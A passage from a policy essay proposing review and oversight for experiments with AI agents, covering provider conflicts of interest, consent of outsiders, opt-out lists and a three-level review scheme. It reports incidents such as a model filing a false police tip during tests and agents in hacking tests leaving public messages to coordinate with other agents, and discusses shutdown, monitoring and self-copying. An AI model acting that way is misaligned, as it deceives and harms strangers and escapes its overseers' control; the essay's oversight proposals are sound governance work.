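#### Money and reputation

Refusing an experiment costs the provider a sale. If 500 agents each used $20 of model time a day, a four-week experiment would bring in $280,000. Losing one such sale would hardly matter to a large AI company, but losing thousands would.

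Concern for its reputation may push the model provider the other way, since some people blamed Anthropic for the email to Rob Pike. That could make the provider careful about harm to strangers, but also too strict with its critics. It is a poor judge of whether a study like *Agents of Chaos* should go ahead.

#### Providers' own experiments

The conflict is worse when the provider runs the experiment itself. In one test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. When the model reached a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the police tip form and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description of the perpetrator, although the page gave no description (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

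Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Anthropic's models sent the tip and filed visa forms during tests. Anthropic had forbidden the model that sent the tip to log in, buy things or enter personal data, but had not mentioned forms. An outside reviewer who asked what the agent might send to strangers would have had a good chance of noticing this gap. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so the harm was small, but Anthropic did not disclose the tip, dated 18 July, until 9 October.

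Providers may not find their own mistakes without outside pressure. Anthropic started a large review of its hacking tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It checked 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which came to light in August while the company was gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

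A provider can also decide not to disclose an incident. OpenAI knew about the German wiki incident but had declined to disclose it before two outside researchers found 15,000 edits by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient and that companies should be required to report.

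#### Separating approval from the power to stop

One solution is to let the provider stop an experiment but not approve it. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes something close to this for models with dangerous biological abilities. Users would need a biosafety certification or assurance before getting access.

An independent panel could decide whether a team may start an agent experiment, and the provider would supply the model only after seeing the approval. The provider could still cut the team off immediately in an emergency. The team should then be able to appeal to the panel, so that the provider can't use safety as an excuse to end an embarrassing study.

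This doesn't work as well when the provider is also the operator, because it would have to act against itself. An outside monitor could watch a live feed of the agents' actions and order a shutdown. The company's staff could refuse to carry it out, but the monitor would know. The law could also require the company that owns the computers to cut the agents off when a regulator orders it to. That gives little extra protection when the same company owns the model and the data centre, as Google does.

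### Outsiders who can't give consent

An operator can't ask outsiders for permission in advance if the agents will choose whom to contact. Jordan describes three principles for experiments on animals, which can't consent either: replace the animals where possible, reduce their number, and refine the procedure to cause less suffering. Reviewers could apply similar principles to strangers by asking the team to use volunteers where that works, contact fewer people, and make each contact less of a nuisance. Some people would still receive messages they hadn't agreed to.

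Emergency medicine is a closer comparison. Since 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed researchers to test some emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent. The researchers must first consult representatives of the community and announce the trial publicly. Some have also offered bracelets that people can wear to opt out. Patients in these trials may benefit from the treatment, but people who receive an unwanted email from an AI agent usually don't benefit from it, so running an agent experiment without consent is harder to justify.

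#### Community representatives

American ethics boards must include at least one member from outside the institution. One outsider can't represent everyone an agent might email, and may not know how volunteer programmers feel about automated messages. Reviewers should instead consult people from the groups the agents are most likely to contact, such as forum moderators, charity workers and maintainers of open-source software. Any of Pike's colleagues could have taken a few minutes to warn Sage about the thank-you notes.

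A group's representative should be able to keep the agents away from that group, but letting one group veto an experiment that never affects it would be excessive. Representatives can't protect people whom nobody expected the agents to contact, so the agents' software should block contact with groups the reviewers haven't considered.

#### Advance notice

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) shows that researchers can tell people about an experiment without spoiling it. The researchers submitted AI-written papers to a workshop at a leading AI conference, with approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board and the cooperation of the organisers. The human reviewers knew that a few papers were AI-generated, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing them. The researchers withdrew all the AI papers afterwards.

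That was easy to arrange because the organisers knew who the reviewers were. If agents may write to anyone, hardly any of the recipients will see an announcement on the experimenter's website, but it is still worth publishing because someone who gets a strange message can look it up. It should say who runs the experiment, when it ends, which addresses the agents use and how to complain.

#### Opt-out lists

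An opt-out list would let people refuse contact from all experimental agents. The US Federal Trade Commission rejected a national do-not-email list in 2004, partly because spammers could have used it to find working addresses. To reduce that risk, the list's owner could keep the addresses private and only tell operators whether a given address was on it. Someone could still check guessed addresses this way, so the owner would have to limit the number of queries.

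The larger problem is that people would have to sign up to avoid experiments they had never heard of. If 2 percent did so, the other 98 percent would be unprotected. Letting organisations sign up would help, since a charity could then exclude all its staff at once. Every message should also include a link that stops further contact from every agent in the group. Otherwise a person who turns down one agent could hear from another the next day.

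None of these measures amounts to consent. They are reasonable when the likely harm is a wasted minute, but they don't make it acceptable to risk someone's savings or publish accusations against them.

### One possible design with three levels of review

The following scheme is one possible design, and its thresholds are illustrative. An experiment goes to the highest level that any of its features requires.

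| Feature | Self-certification | Expert review | National review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that can reach live systems | Up to 20 | 21 to 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Contact with strangers | Up to 100 people, with a person approving each message | Up to 100,000 people | More than 100,000 people |
| Spending by the agents | Up to $1,000 | Up to $1 million | More than $1 million |
| Copying and computing power | Agents can't copy themselves or hire computers | Agents can do so only within the operator's own accounts | Agents can do so outside the operator's accounts |
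| Model capability | Publicly available, and either has its provider's safeguards on or can't break into a practice network | Publicly available without safeguards, and can break into a weakly defended practice network | Unreleased, or can break into a well-defended practice network without safeguards |
| Time to stop every agent, as measured in a rehearsal | Under 5 minutes | Under an hour | Longer, or unknown |
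| Time limit for a decision | None needed | Two weeks | 30 days |

A practice network is a simulated company network for testing hacking skills, like the ones AISI already uses. The same limits should apply to products.

Under self-certification, the operator would publish a short safety form and could then start immediately. An official would audit a random sample of the forms. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for describing agent experiments in advance. The template is meant to make results more credible, but a safety form could build on it by adding the agents' accounts, budgets and stopping rules.

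An independent panel would do the expert reviews. The national body would handle the rest, and its head would personally sign each approval, as Inglesby and Lipsitch recommended for enhanced pathogens. For sealed tests, the national body would have to approve a test environment rather than each test, and spot-check its use, because nobody could read 141,006 separate proposals.

The scheme would have sorted some known cases sensibly. The App Store test would have needed only a form. The AI Village would have needed expert review from the start, even with only four agents, because they could email strangers without anyone checking the messages. The test that sent the false police tip would have needed expert review for a similar reason. AISI's hacking tests would have gone to national review. This is weak evidence for the thresholds, since it is easy to choose thresholds that fit past incidents.

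#### The 500-agent proposal

The invented proposal for 500 agents would need at least expert review because of its size. It could also have to go to the national body, for two reasons. If the agents can pay a hosting company or sign up for a free trial with one, they can hire computers outside the operator's control. And if each agent writes to ten new people a day, the group will contact 140,000 people in four weeks.

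The team could avoid national review by blocking hosting companies and limiting each agent to two new contacts a day, for a total of 28,000 across all agents. Spending 30 seconds checking each first message would take about 233 hours, or about one and a half people working full-time for the four weeks. The scheme would give the team a reason to make the experiment safer before any reviewer had read the proposal.

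The panel would then ask:

- Which decision will the results inform, and could volunteers provide most of the answer?
- Which websites, accounts and programs can the agents use, and does software enforce those limits?
- Can the agents communicate anywhere the team can't see?
- Who watches the agents at night, and can that person stop them without calling anyone?
- What happens to the agents' web accounts, posts and scheduled tasks when the experiment ends?

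The panel would probably require the team to start with 20 agents, have a person approve first messages, and use a live monitor with written limits. Each message would have to name the human operator and include a link for ending contact. The team would also have to rehearse a shutdown at a moment a panel member chooses. Closing the accounts with the model provider might stop the agents from running, but an email that one of them had scheduled for the next morning would still go out.

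Approval would apply to one stage at a time and lapse if the team switched to a more capable model. The panel might also require insurance or a deposit to cover complaints.

The panel should refuse an experiment if the rehearsal leaves any agent running, if the agents can still copy themselves to computers the team doesn't control, or if volunteers could answer the question nearly as well. It could still refuse a well-designed experiment if the agents might do $500 million of damage and the team can't show that the chance of this is well below the break-even figure of about 1 in 280.

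#### A team that splits its project

A team could split one experiment across 25 forms, each covering 20 agents and filed under a different name. The rules should therefore count agents together if they share an operator, a funder or a goal, or if they can message one another. Model providers could help by reporting groups of accounts that use the same payment card or nearly identical instructions.

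Random audits also work against this tactic. If officials audit 10 percent of forms, a team that files 25 has about a 93 percent chance of having at least one audited. The penalty for deliberate splitting should be the same as for starting without approval.

If the team fully separates the groups, it loses much of what it wanted to learn about how 500 agents interact. But the groups may not stay separate. In AISI's hacking tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using its accounts, which later agents found and followed. Reviewers should therefore check whether the groups can use the same public websites, even if the operator never connects them directly.

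The scheme does not work well when 25 strangers each copy the same instructions from a forum, because each is a separate operator who only has to fill in a form. Limits on the websites and email services that all their agents use would be more effective than reviewing the projects.

#### A hobbyist with an open-weight model

A hobbyist who downloads a capable open-weight model and removes its safeguards would need expert or national review, depending on how well the model can hack. But no provider could enforce that requirement, and the hobbyist might never have heard of it.

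Running hundreds of agents on a large model usually means renting computers, so the company that rents them out has a chance to notice the experiment. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes licensing cloud companies and large data centres and requiring them to know who their customers are. A cloud company could then ask for proof of approval before renting out enough computing power for a large group of agents. The proposed threshold is 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly a thousand times what a good graphics card in a home computer can do, so a few agents running at home would be far below it.

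For those agents, the best safeguards are probably the default settings in the software that runs them. A program such as OpenClaw could limit new contacts to a few a day, require approval before an agent spends money, and show the self-certification form when someone raises the limits. A careless hobbyist would probably leave most of these settings alone, but a determined one could remove them in minutes. Email services, payment companies and the police would then have to deal with the results.
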